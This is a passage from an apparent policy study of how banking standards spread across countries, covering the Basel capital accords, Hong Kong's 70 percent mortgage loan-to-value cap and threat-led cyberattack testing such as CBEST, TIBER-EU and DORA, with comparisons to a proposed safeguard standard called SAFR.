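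The timing supports Oatley and Nabors's argument. The shared problem already existed in 1984, when the governors turned Volcker down, but agreement came only after the Americans had bypassed them. The Committee's calculations also showed that Japanese and French banks fell short of the ratios under discussion, while Swiss banks met them comfortably.

The final terms fit their argument less well. Japanese banks held large amounts of shares that had risen in value, and the Accord let banks count 45 percent of such unrealised gains as supplementary capital. That was a generous concession if the Americans mainly wanted to hurt Japanese banks. By March 1990, nine of Japan's twelve big city banks already met the standard due at the end of 1992, according to GAO. The banks came under serious pressure when the Tokyo stock market fell and reduced this capital.

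Kapstein's account probably explains why bank supervisors wanted a common standard, and Oatley and Nabors's account probably explains why they got one in 1987. In both accounts, the countries that pushed for the standard had markets that foreign banks could not do without, an advantage that Singapore lacks.

### What eight percent means

The Accord requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates these by multiplying each asset by a weight that reflects how likely the borrower is to default. The table applies the weights in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) to an invented bank with $1 billion of assets.

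| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | $200 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to German banks | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Home mortgages | $300 million | 50% | $150 million |
| Loans to companies | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $570 million |

The bank needs 8 percent of $570 million, or $45.6 million, and at least half of that must be core capital. If it has $50 million, its ratio is 8.8 percent and it passes. If it then sells the government bonds and lends the money to companies, its total assets stay at $1 billion and its capital at $50 million, but its risk-weighted assets rise to $770 million. The ratio drops to 6.5 percent, and the bank has to raise another $11.6 million in capital or cut its risk-weighted assets.

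Amrein describes the 8 percent minimum as a compromise. The Committee did not derive it from a theory of how much capital is safe. The Committee had considered 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987, and most banks' ratios were already between 7 and 10 percent.

The weights were also crude. A loan to a company with a top credit rating counted the same as one to a heavily indebted start-up, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Mortgages got a 50 percent weight whether the bank had lent half the price of the home or most of it. Hong Kong's limits on mortgage lending address that difference directly.

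But anyone could check whether a bank had reached 8 percent, including a supervisor in Lagos, a ratings analyst in New York or the bank's competitors. GAO found that the common standard had made it easier to compare banks' strength, and that market participants were demanding more disclosure as a result. SAFR has no equivalent number that outsiders can check.

The weights also favoured members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and a few others with special lending arrangements with the IMF. A bank that made a two-year loan of $10 million to a bank in Turkey, an OECD member, had to hold $160,000 of capital against it. The same loan to a bank in Singapore, which was not a member, required $800,000. So the Accord affected countries outside the Committee whether or not they adopted it.

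### From twelve countries to more than a hundred

The Committee wanted non-members to follow its framework, so it sent both the proposals and the final text to supervisors worldwide and encouraged them to apply it to banks with significant international business. Some non-members had started paying attention before the Committee had agreed on anything. The FCO's *Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking's annual report for 1986* (1987) lists the US-British agreement first among three factors that would affect supervision in Hong Kong.

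By the early 2000s more than 100 countries had written the Accord into their domestic rules, according to the Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*. A hundred regulators would not have arrived independently at 8 percent and the same risk weights, so they were copying the Accord, though why they did so is harder to explain.

Countries that had no vote on the Basel standards adopted them in large part to gain access to foreign markets. When a bank wants to open a branch abroad, the host supervisor judges the home country's regulation against the Basel standards. If the home rules fall short, the host may insist on a separately incorporated subsidiary, which costs more to run. A 1991 American law required officials to compare foreign banks' capital rules with Basel's, as the Federal Reserve and Treasury's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992) explains. *The Limits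 of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) cites research showing that getting banks into such markets was a major reason Taiwan and Korea adopted the Accord in the 1990s.

Some banks inside Japan had the same motive. The government applied the Accord only to banks with offices abroad and let domestic banks choose whether to follow it. By August 1990, 91 banks were following it and 64 were not. Officials told GAO that the volunteers were banks planning to expand overseas.

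Investors and rating agencies also put pressure on countries to adopt the standards. A 2019 policy brief published by IIMA, a Japanese research institute, describes regulators in poorer countries who adopted Basel standards to attract foreign capital or protect a credit rating, even where the standards suited their banks badly. The brief draws partly on Jones and Zeitz's work, so it is not independent confirmation of their findings.

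The IMF and the World Bank also encouraged adoption, and after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s they began assessing countries' financial systems against international standards. This looks like a fairly mild form of the coercion that Simmons and colleagues describe. Walter notes in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* that the standards remained voluntary, which sharply limited how far either institution could enforce them. The Committee had no blacklist like those that governments later used against money laundering.

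Regulators also had reasons to adopt the standards without pressure from a large state. Writing bank rules from scratch is expensive, and an official who has followed international best practice is less likely to be blamed when a bank fails. In China, supervisors could use the standards to gain independence from politicians. A financial centre trying to grow could use them to show investors that it was sophisticated.

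### What the surveys found

The accords grew from 30 pages in Basel I to more than 300 in Basel II (2004) and more than 600 in Basel III (from 2010). Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. Basel III, written after the 2008 financial crisis, required more and better capital and added rules on liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to meet withdrawals and other payments when they fall due.

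Jones and Zeitz measured how much of the standards non-members had adopted, using surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors. The Institute asked regulators outside the Committee which parts they had in force and since when. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and counted a component as adopted if the regulator had published a final rule.

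By 2015, 71 of 100 jurisdictions reported adopting at least one component of Basel II, and 41 at least one of Basel III. These counts overstate how fully the standards were adopted, because jurisdictions reported an average of only 3.5 of the ten Basel II components and 1.3 of the eight in Basel III. Basel III was still new, but Basel II was more than a decade old and its adoption had levelled off.

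| What regulators outside the Committee had adopted by 2015 | Jurisdictions, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Basel II: rules on credit risk | 59 |
| Basel II: rules on operational risk, such as fraud or system failure | 57 |
| Basel II: rules on market risk | 38 |
| Basel II: banks' own models for at least one type of risk | 19 |
| Basel III: stricter definition of capital | 34 |
| Basel III: extra capital buffer for bad times | 24 |
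| Basel III: minimum stock of easily sold assets | 21 |
| Basel III: buffer that rises during credit booms | 16 |

Non-members mostly adopted the simple parts and left out those that needed large teams of specialists. Ethiopia stayed with Basel I, partly because it lacked staff and money. Ghana and Laos reported no steps towards Basel II. *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019) contrasts Colombia, which had adopted six of the ten components in 2008, with Madagascar, which had adopted one.

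Participation in the surveys was voluntary and nobody outside checked the answers, although spot checks of national laws found them generally accurate. Regulators who had adopted the standards were probably more likely to reply, which would make adoption look higher than it was. Madagascar's record also seems inconsistent, since the 2017 study lists it among the countries that had taken no steps towards Basel II by 2015.

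Jones and Zeitz then tested which features of a country were associated with wider adoption. They had data on 115 jurisdictions for Basel II in 2008 and 100 for Basel III in 2015. Because figures for poorer countries were often missing, they tested one explanation at a time while controlling for the size of the financial sector, measured by lending to private borrowers as a share of GDP. Financial sector size was the most reliable predictor. A country one standard deviation higher on this measure had adopted about two more components of Basel II.

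The results on international banks bear most directly on SAFR. Countries with at least one bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II, and 0.76 more of Basel III, than otherwise similar countries. But the share of a country's banking assets in foreign hands made no significant difference, as it should have if foreign banks were bringing the standards in and pressing local regulators to adopt them. The regressions are simple and cannot establish causes, and a foreign bank might follow Basel rules internally without the local regulator changing anything. Even so, the results suggest that regulators responded more to their own banks' ambitions abroad than to foreign banks at home. For SAFR, the presence of HSBC or J.P. Morgan in a country may matter less to its regulator than whether local banks need approval from supervisors who expect such safeguards.

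### Rules on paper

All these figures count published rules. They do not show whether supervisors enforced the rules or banks obeyed them, and Jones and Zeitz decline to draw conclusions about either.

Andrew Walter's 2008 research on East Asia found that countries could bring their laws and guidelines into line with international standards without banks and supervisors changing their behaviour. In Malaysia and Thailand, powerful families owned banks that lent heavily to the owners' other businesses. Disclosure rules would have exposed those loans, and the banks strongly resisted them. A government in that position can publish the rule to satisfy foreign investors, then leave it unenforced to avoid angering the families.

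Elsewhere, the supervisor may be willing to enforce the rules but too weak to do so. In French-speaking West Africa, the regional banking commission lacked the power to make banks correct violations, and a new capital standard would not have changed that.

Some countries could adopt the Basel capital ratio and look up to date while changing little, because their banks already complied. More than a third of African regulators required more capital than Basel II or III did. In a 2011 World Bank survey of non-members, only 15 percent said that Basel II had significantly affected how much capital their banks held.

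The rich countries that wrote the Accord had a similar problem. Their banks met the 8 percent capital requirement as written, but they moved safer loans off their balance sheets and kept the riskier ones, so their ratios made them look healthier than they were. Oatley reports a Federal Reserve estimate that the securities used for this equalled more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

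The Committee's main response has been peer assessment. Since 2012 it has published regular reports on whether members are adopting Basel III on time, and has sent teams from other members to compare each country's rules with the Basel text. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* reports that the Committee had reviewed every member's risk-based capital rules by 2016, and that many countries improved their rules during the reviews. The process has no formal penalties, but regulators presumably dislike having their peers list their omissions in public, and they can often fix them before the report appears.

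The assessments work best at detecting missing or diluted rules. Because they compare texts, they are less likely to detect loose enforcement by a country that has copied the rules faithfully. The programme does not cover non-members, where Jones and Zeitz found the least adoption.

### Seats for Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore and Hong Kong joined the Committee in June 2009, when it expanded after the financial crisis to take in the rest of the G20. They had some say in its work before then. Supervisors from outside the original group, including some from offshore centres, had helped to write a 1996 report on cross-border banking and the Committee's 1997 core principles for supervision. But Basel III was the first capital accord that Singapore and Hong Kong negotiated as members.

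Membership let them help draft the standards and block any they could not accept. In return, they had to implement the standards and submit to peer assessment. Membership does not prove that they influenced the standards, though, and no particular provision of Basel III is known to have come from either of them.

Membership also does not guarantee that large states will keep their promises. The Committee finished the last part of Basel III in 2017. American regulators proposed rules to implement it in July 2023, met heavy opposition from banks, and started again with a new proposal on 19 March 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025, but postponed the rules on trading risks until January 2027 so that its banks would not bear the cost before their American competitors did.

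## Hong Kong's mortgage lending limits

A loan-to-value limit caps a mortgage at a fixed share of the home's value. Hong Kong's banks adopted a limit of 70 percent in 1991. Unlike the Basel Accord, the Hong Kong rule had no backing from a large state, and countries didn't need to copy it to get their banks into foreign markets. Yet by the end of 2016, at least 36 economies had numerical loan-to-value limits. Hong Kong could show them an unusually good record, since very few borrowers stopped paying when its property market crashed in 1997 and 1998.

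### What a 70 percent cap does

Suppose a home costs HK$10 million, and its price halves before the buyer has repaid any of the mortgage. The table compares a loan at Hong Kong's limit with a loan for 90 percent of the purchase price.

| Invented figures | 70 percent loan | 90 percent loan |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's deposit | HK$3 million | HK$1 million |
| Loan | HK$7 million | HK$9 million |
| Value of the home after the fall | HK$5 million | HK$5 million |
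| Bank's loss if the buyer stops paying | HK$2 million | HK$4 million |
| Price fall the bank can absorb without loss | 30 percent | 10 percent |

Both buyers lose their whole deposit and owe more than the home is worth. The bank loses money only if the buyer also stops paying, and it then loses half as much on the smaller loan. So a 70 percent cap protects a bank against a price fall of up to 30 percent, but only partly when prices halve.

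The cap is hard on people with good incomes and few savings. A couple who could afford the payments on a HK$9 million loan but have saved only HK$1 million cannot buy a HK$10 million home. In 1999 the government-owned Hong Kong Mortgage Corporation began insuring loans of up to 90 percent of a home's price for buyers who met its criteria, covering the bank's losses on the part above 70 percent. When people called for a looser cap in 2002, the regulator replied in *The 70% guideline on residential mortgage lending* (HKMA, 2002) that the guideline limited the bank's risk and not the buyer's borrowing. In the example, the bank and the corporation would each lose HK$2 million on the 90 percent loan, so part of the risk moves from the banks to the government.

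### From bank practice to supervisory policy

Before 1991, Hong Kong law let banks hold less capital against mortgages of up to 90 percent of a home's value. Supervisors thought this encouraged dangerous lending. They planned to lower the threshold to 70 percent and issue a matching guideline, according to *Evolution of 70% loan-to-value policy* (2009), a column by Joseph Yam, then chief executive of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. When consulted, the banks offered to adopt the 70 percent limit voluntarily, and the supervisors dropped the change to the law. Yam believed that the banks shared the supervisors' concern, but also suspected that they wanted to remain free to lend above 70 percent occasionally without holding more capital against those loans.

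The banks volunteered the cap after learning what the supervisors would otherwise do, so Yam is only partly right to call it an industry initiative. *Financial and Monetary Affairs*, a Hong Kong report from about 1995, adds that the government issued several warnings about mortgage lending in 1991 before leading lenders responded that November.

The cap then became more binding in stages. In 1992, according to Yam's column, supervisors asked banks not to exceed the limit too often, even for their most valued clients. In September 1995, the HKMA restated the 70 percent ceiling in a guideline (HKMA, 1995), and in November the government told the legislature that the cap was long-term regulatory policy. By 2004, examiners were visiting lenders to check compliance, according to HKMA's *Residential mortgage lending ("RML")* (2004). The cap never became a statute, but a Hong Kong bank that ignores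 a guideline puts its authorization in question.

Hong Kong relied on mortgage lending limits partly because it can't raise interest rates to cool a housing boom, as central banks usually can. It has pegged its dollar to the US dollar since 1983, and to hold the peg it has to keep its interest rates close to American ones. When the Federal Reserve cut rates in the early 1990s to revive the American economy, borrowing became cheaper in Hong Kong in the middle of a property boom, and the authorities had to act on lending directly.

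Unlike many countries, Hong Kong had no building societies or similar lenders, so buyers had few ways to get around a cap on bank mortgages. Mortgages were also a large part of the banks' business. *Loan-to-Value Ratio as a Macro-Prudential Tool* (Wong, Fong and colleagues, 2011) puts them at between 20 and 37 percent of domestic lending from 1991 onwards.

The HKMA has adjusted the cap several times since. In January 1997, after prices had risen 30 percent in a year, it recommended a limit of 60 percent for homes worth more than HK$12 million. It restored the 70 percent limit for these homes in 2001, then tightened limits again from 2009, to as little as 50 percent for expensive homes. In October 2024 it returned to a single limit of 70 percent, according to Caproasia (2024).

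### The crash of 1997 and 1998

Property prices fell by more than 40 percent between September 1997 and September 1998. At the end of 1998, only 0.84 percent of mortgages were more than 90 days overdue. That share never rose above 1.43 percent in later years.

Prices fell by more than the 30 percent down payment that the cap required, so anyone who had borrowed the maximum at the peak owed more than the home was worth. Most of these borrowers kept paying, which the cap alone can't explain. Lenders in Hong Kong can pursue a borrower for whatever the sale of the home doesn't cover, so they had little to gain by defaulting. Many other owners presumably avoided this position because they had bought years earlier at lower prices.

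Wong and colleagues compared 13 economies using data from 1991 to 2010 to estimate what the cap contributed. Hong Kong, Korea, Malaysia and Singapore had caps, and the other nine did not. When property prices fell by 1 percent, the share of mortgages in arrears rose by 0.35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the economies with caps and by 1.29 in the others. This difference was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Arrears also seemed to rise less in the economies with caps when economic growth slowed, but that difference was not significant.

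They then simulated the Hong Kong crash assuming that every bank had lent 90 percent. At the 95 percent confidence level, arrears rose to 1.71 percent without the cap and 1.11 percent with it. Their summary compares the 1.71 percent with the actual rate of 0.84 percent, which makes the cap look more effective than it was in the simulation. Credit losses were 1.87 percent of the banks' capital without the cap and 0.46 percent with it. If these numbers are right, the cap cut losses by three quarters, but the banks would have survived without it.

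The estimates are fragile for other reasons too. The arrears data for Hong Kong begin in 1998, when the crash was already under way, and those for the other three economies with caps begin between 1999 and 2005. The method adjusts for steady differences between economies, but not for differences in how borrowers react to falling prices. If Hong Kong's borrowers kept paying because the law gave them no way out of their debts, that would appear in the estimates as an effect of the cap. One table also gives identical figures for property price growth and GDP growth in all 13 economies, which must be an error, though perhaps only in the table. The four researchers also worked for the HKMA, which had an interest in the result.

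Nier (2025), in *Macroprudential Policy*, summarises later and better evidence from a study of more than 2,000 banks in 31 countries between 1995 and 2023. When interest rates or unemployment rose, banks lost less on loans in countries with tight limits on borrowers. But most countries with such limits adopted them well before that result was published.

### Into the international toolkit

The 2008 financial crisis persuaded regulators that checking banks one at a time was not enough. They wanted macroprudential tools, which protect the financial system as a whole, but had few. In his June 2009 column, Yam argued that the cooperation between banks and supervisors that had produced the cap would help Hong Kong adopt this approach. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and hosts the Basel Committee, published a version of the Hong Kong study, the HKMA's *Loan-to-value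 ratio as a macroprudential tool* (2011), in one of its volumes.

The IMF also took up the idea. A 2013 report listed such caps among the main macroprudential tools and counted 24 countries that already had them, according to Banking Day's *IMF urges regulators to consider LVR caps*. Jácome and Mitra (2015), in *LTV and DTI Limits*, examined how the limits worked in six economies, including Hong Kong. Gatt (2024), in *Loan-to-value limits as a macroprudential policy tool*, argues that regulators introduced the caps before there was much theory about them, so an official in 2010 who wanted to know whether a cap worked would have had to look at places that had tried one.

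Counts of adoption differ because researchers count different things. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) had data on 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. Their summary on VoxEU reports caps in 21 percent of country-years, where a country-year is one country in one year. This average over the whole period doesn't show the growth in adoption. Öztunc and Wech (2017), in *Macroprudential Policies*, used the same data to count adoption by year in 40 mostly European countries. Two had caps in 2000, seven in 2009 and fifteen in 2013.

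Later surveys are broader. *The IMF's Annual Macroprudential Policy Survey* (Nier, Baba and colleagues, 2018) recorded 62 loan-to-value restrictions among the 141 jurisdictions that replied. Some are looser than Hong Kong's, since the survey includes rules that only limit how many high-ratio loans a bank makes. *Digging Deeper* (Alam, Alter and colleagues, 2019) found that loan-to-value limits were the most widely used macroprudential tool in advanced economies by the end of 2016.

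The caps seem to restrain borrowing. Alam and colleagues estimate that lowering the limit by one percentage point cuts household credit growth by about 0.7 points over the following year, for total changes of less than ten points. The effect on house prices is less certain. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven found no statistically significant effect, while Moretti and Riva, in *The Impact of Borrower-Based Measures*, found that limits on borrowers slowed house price growth in 17 European countries.

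Spanish regulators penalised high-ratio mortgages before 2008, but the cap failed. Banks owned most of the appraisal companies, and *Constraints on LTV as a macroprudential tool* describes how appraisers adjusted their valuations to what clients needed. If an appraiser values a HK$10 million home at HK$12.9 million, a HK$9 million loan falls within a 70 percent limit. Hong Kong's old mortgage law used the purchase price or the market value, whichever was lower, which makes the limit much harder to evade this way. A country that copied the percentage but not this rule could comply on paper and still have risky loans.

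### Did other countries follow Hong Kong?

Hong Kong was early to cap mortgage lending. It had its cap by 1991, and the 2000 count found caps in only two of 40 countries. Singapore and Korea also had caps, which they tightened in 1996 and 2002 respectively. Nobody has established which country was first, and the IMF's database, which starts in 1990, misses some older limits.

There is little sign that others borrowed Hong Kong's text or structure. Alam and colleagues found 36 economies with numerical limits in 2016, where the average limit ranged from 47 to 95 percent, with a median of about 75. Sharing the basic idea doesn't show borrowing either, because mortgage lenders everywhere judge risk by comparing a loan with the value of the property.

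There is much better evidence that institutions abroad knew about Hong Kong's limits. Besides the BIS and IMF publications, a Bank of Finland paper, *A DSGE-based assessment of nonlinear loan-to-Value policies*, used Hong Kong as its case study. Wong and colleagues also thank participants at a workshop that Sweden's central bank held on 12 November 2010. Sweden had already introduced its own cap, of 85 percent, on 1 October, so the workshop is not evidence that Sweden took the idea from Hong Kong.

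The 2008 crisis is a serious rival explanation for the spread of lending caps. Hong Kong's arrears figures had been available for about a decade by then, but few of the 40 countries had acted on them. Eight more adopted caps in the four years after 2009. After the crisis, European countries could also learn from each other. Slovakia issued non-binding limits in 2014 and made them binding in 2017, according to the IMF's *Slovak Republic* (2025). Hong Kong had followed a similar path two decades earlier, but Slovakia had plenty of nearer examples.

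The crisis explains why so many countries acted when they did. Hong Kong's record, along with Korea's and Singapore's, probably helps explain why they chose this tool. This influence is modest, but it is learning in Simmons and colleagues' sense, and a small jurisdiction needed no market power to exert it. The record was easy to read from abroad because it consisted of a large fall in prices and a low rate of arrears, but it took seven years and a crash to produce. SAFR has no comparable record yet, and a bank has less reason to publish that it blocked a bad payment than a central bank has to publish arrears.

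New Zealand's inflation target spread faster. In March 1990 the government and the central bank agreed to bring inflation down to between 0 and 2 percent a year by the end of 1992. Inflation had often exceeded 10 percent in the 1970s and 1980s, and it was below 2 percent by the end of 1991. Anyone abroad could look up the number, as with Hong Kong's arrears. Canada announced targets in February 1991, Britain in October 1992 and Sweden in January 1993, and dozens of other countries have adopted them since. Canada acted before New Zealand had reached its goal, which doesn't fit the usual account that these countries copied New Zealand after watching the target work. Britain and Sweden could see the result, but both had just abandoned fixed exchange rates under pressure from currency markets and urgently needed a replacement.

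## Simulated cyberattacks on live bank systems

Unlike Hong Kong's mortgage cap, threat-led testing has spread with hardly any public results. In such a test, a bank hires specialists to attack its own live systems as a criminal group or a hostile state would, and most of its staff don't know the attack is a test.

The Bank of England started the first scheme for these tests, CBEST, in 2014. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, adapted it in 2016 under the name TIBER, and the European Central Bank turned the Dutch version into a European framework in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required large financial institutions to undergo these tests. A voluntary Dutch scheme thus became binding EU law in about nine years. But the first version was British, and the Netherlands is small only relative to the EU. The Netherlands also had a vote in the institutions that adopted its scheme,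 and Singapore would not have one.

### Who runs a test and who sees the results

Banks have long paid for penetration tests, in which specialists look for weaknesses in a particular system. The bank's security staff know about the test and help set its limits, and it usually takes weeks. *Varying shades of red* (Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong, 2019) contrasts this with a threat-led test, which takes months and covers the bank's employees and procedures as well as its software. A threat-led test is meant to show whether the bank notices an intruder and responds well.

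The attack takes place on live systems because a copy of a payment system may contain the same flaws as the original, but it can't show whether the staff on duty would notice an intruder. Live testing can crash a system or destroy data, so the bank has to prepare for both and can halt the attack at any time. DNB's *TIBER-NL Guide* (2020) also limits how closely testers can imitate real criminals, such as by banning blackmail, kidnapping and bribing employees.

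The bank commissions and pays for the test. It hires one team to study who might attack it and how, and another to carry out the attack. The two may come from the same company but have to work separately, so that the attackers don't simply choose their favourite methods. Inside the bank, only a small control team knows about the test. In the Dutch scheme this team includes the head of information security and a senior executive. If the bank's defenders detect the attack and are about to call the police, the control team has to step in.

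A test manager from the central bank or supervisor follows the test but doesn't run it. The manager reviews the scope and the attack scenarios and can withdraw official recognition if the test falls below the standard.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018), the bank keeps the detailed technical findings, and its supervisor receives a summary and a plan for fixing the problems. This secrecy makes sense because a list of a bank's unrepaired weaknesses would help real attackers, but it also means outsiders can't tell how well any particular bank did. The public gets only general lessons, such as those in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). When the ECB (2018) announced its framework, it said the tests would show firms their strengths and weaknesses rather than end in a pass or fail, so there is no grade to publish either.

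### From London to Amsterdam

Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework* describes CBEST as the first scheme of its type led by a central bank. The Bank of England developed it with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and CREST, an industry body that certifies security testers.

DNB learned of CBEST through an international working group on cyber resilience, according to *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019). It then consulted the Bank of England directly. Reusing the British text was easy because the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016) carries a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they give credit. DNB acknowledges in its own guide's copyright notice that the guide contains material from the British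 document, with DNB's changes, which proves the borrowing as clearly as the Hong Kong manual's thanks to the Basel Committee.

DNB kept most of the test but changed the role of the authorities. The British authorities ran CBEST as supervisors and wanted firms to comply with it. DNB acted as a convener and made participation voluntary. It also placed its test team on its central banking side, away from its supervisors. Some people had worried that a serious finding would bring immediate supervisory measures, which would have given banks a reason to prefer a gentle test. Each bank told its supervisor the outcome itself. The supervisor looked at the summary and the repair plan, and could read more detailed results at the bank.

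DNB ran pilot tests in 2017, including one on itself, and each took six to nine months. The pilots led DNB to prepare a single report on threats to the whole sector, which cut the cost to individual institutions. By 2019 every core institution in the Dutch financial system had completed a test. Participation was voluntary, but these institutions belonged to a small group that already worked with DNB on crisis management, so a refusal would have stood out.

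Hielkema and Kleijmeer credit the trust between DNB and the banks for much of this success. Both worked at DNB, so they are not neutral on whether its approach worked better than Britain's.

### One test for several countries

As more European countries considered their own schemes, the ECB worried that these would be incompatible. Its framework gives the example of a company with its head office in Germany that is also important to the financial systems of the Netherlands and Belgium. Without a common framework, the company might have to go through three tests, and three sets of outsiders would learn where it was vulnerable. If each test took as long as the Dutch pilots, the testing would take 18 to 27 months in total.

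TIBER-EU offered such companies mutual recognition, meaning that authorities in one country accept a test that another country's authority has overseen. In the example, the Dutch and Belgian authorities could join the German test or rely on it. Either way, the test had to meet all the framework's mandatory requirements. The company's board and the outside testers signed a statement that it had, and the German authority confirmed that it had overseen the test. The German authority could also declare the test invalid.

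Recognition gave each country a practical reason to adopt the framework its neighbours used. If a country had designed its own test, even a better one, its international banks might have had to take two. A single test would obviously save banks work, though the evidence that they wanted one comes mostly from the authorities, who consulted them while writing the framework.

Links between central banks also helped this kind of testing spread. The ECB developed TIBER-EU jointly with the EU's national central banks, so many of the institutions that later decided whether to adopt it had helped write it. The ECB also hosts a Knowledge Centre where national test teams compare their experiences, so they can learn from tests whose results they cannot publish.

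By November 2019, six countries had adopted the framework, and the ECB applied it to the payment and settlement systems it oversees. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* now lists 20 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU. The count of 20 is weaker evidence of voluntary adoption, because countries that joined from December 2022 may have done so partly to prepare for the new legal duty.

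### From framework to law

The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022 to govern how financial firms manage technology risks. DORA requires institutions selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, though the authorities can change the frequency. It leaves the details to a technical standard.

Legislators required the drafters to write that standard "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework". According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the aim was to avoid differing approaches within the EU. The EU's three financial supervisory agencies wrote the draft in agreement with the ECB. The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), entered into force in July 2025. According to its preamble, it "mirrors the methodology, process and structure" of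 testing under TIBER-EU. Britain, which devised the original test, had no vote on DORA because it had left the EU before the law passed.

The table compares the regulation with the Dutch scheme as Hielkema and Kleijmeer describe it.

| Feature | Dutch scheme, 2016–2018 | EU rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for institutions that authorities select |
| Length of the attack | Twelve weeks | At least twelve weeks |
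| Who knows in advance | A small team inside the bank | The same, plus the bank's management body |
| Speculative scenario | Part of the test, as "Scenario X" | Optional, and at most one of three or more scenarios |
| Help for testers who get stuck | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who attacks | An outside firm | An outside firm for large banks under ECB supervision; some others may use their own staff for two tests out of three |
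| Testers' qualifications | No accreditation needed | Minimum experience, references and insurance |
| After the attack | Joint review and a repair plan | The same, with deadlines and an official certificate |

Scenario X is the clearest Dutch contribution. DNB added it so that testers could try methods that nobody had used yet but that might appear in future. The regulation likewise permits a scenario based on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". Many of the other shared features could have come from either Britain or the Netherlands, since Hielkema and Kleijmeer acknowledge that the British and European tests closely resemble each other.

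The compulsory tests apply mainly to institutions whose failure could damage the wider financial system. These institutions include the largest banks, payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, and the leading stock exchanges. An authority can exempt an institution whose risks don't justify a test.

Testing and supervision are now less separate than DNB had made them. The regulation "strongly" encourages authorities to stop a test manager from supervising the same institution during the test, but doesn't require it. For large euro-area banks, the ECB's test team is part of the department that carries out on-site inspections, and the bank's regular supervisors assess the results and the repair plan. This gives a bank a reason to steer the testers away from its weakest systems, although the test manager has to approve the scope. A bank still can't fail the test, but if it doesn't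 get the certificate, the ECB may require it to start again.

TIBER-EU, the voluntary framework that shaped DORA, is still used as an unofficial manual for the law. The ECB says DORA and the technical standard set out what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU explains how to do it. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU and EU Digital Operational Resilience* reports that the ECB thought tests based on the technical standard alone would be "challenging". The ECB then revised TIBER-EU to match the standard, as it announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

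### Hong Kong, Singapore and the G7

Hong Kong launched its own scheme, Intelligence-led Cyber Attack Simulation Testing (iCAST), in 2016. The HKMA expected banks with medium or high inherent cyber risk to take part. DNB started TIBER the same year but did not publish its guide until November 2017, so Hong Kong could hardly have copied it. CBEST is a more plausible model because it was two years older, but its age and general similarity to iCAST do not prove that Hong Kong borrowed from it.

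In 2018 the G7 group of large economies published principles for threat-led testing. Kleijmeer and colleagues report that CBEST and TIBER informed these principles, and that together they became "a kind of blueprint" for schemes elsewhere. The Netherlands is not in the G7, so this would be an unusual case of a country influencing a group it doesn't belong to. But the two main accounts of TIBER's influence are not independent of each other, because Raymond Kleijmeer, who worked at DNB, co-wrote both.

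Singapore's guidelines, also from 2018, came from MAS and the country's banking association. They encourage all financial institutions to hold such tests and expect the larger ones to do so. MAS is less involved in the tests than DNB is and concentrates on whether banks fix the problems the tests reveal. Singapore also lets banks use their own staff as attackers because it has few specialists. In June 2018 Hong Kong stopped requiring accreditation for testers, provided that banks carefully assessed the testers' expertise. These changes made the tests easier to carry out in a small market but would have made recognition in Europe difficult, since TIBER-EU then accepted only outside testers.

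Outside Europe, the British original seems to get more of the credit. Tech Newsday's *Canada's big banks, insurers to face tougher cyber tests* reports that Canada's financial regulator credits the Bank of England with first developing the approach behind the Canadian scheme for major institutions. The Dutch contribution was greatest within Europe, where DNB shared a central banking system with the other adopters and the EU could make its text binding. Singapore has no comparable way to spread SAFR.

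### An occasional test and a continuous check

Threat-led tests and runtime safeguards both apply to systems in operation, and both leave the bank responsible for the result. But a runtime safeguard has to work every day, while a test lasts a few months and may not happen again for three years, during which the bank will replace software and staff. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments", even though 13 of them had identified 469 successful attack tactics.

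Mistakes also have different consequences in a test and in a runtime safeguard. If a test threatens to disrupt payments, the control team can pause it and the bank carries on as before. A runtime safeguard is part of the payment process, so every payment it wrongly blocks causes a problem for a customer. A bank will therefore want more evidence before installing a safeguard than before agreeing to a test.

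Mutual recognition would also be harder. A Belgian supervisor can accept a German-led test because it has a fixed scope, an end date and a signed statement. A runtime safeguard changes whenever the bank edits its rules, so a supervisor who approved it in March might be relying on something different by June.

Banks could use threat-led tests to check the safeguards on their AI agents. A bank could ask its testers to trick an agent into proposing a payment that its mandate forbids, then see whether the safeguard stops the payment. EU rules already direct these tests at a bank's critical functions, which would include agents that run its payments. Supervisors in several countries could then recognise the same test without having to agree on how banks should build the safeguard.

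## Securities cooperation and the money-laundering lists

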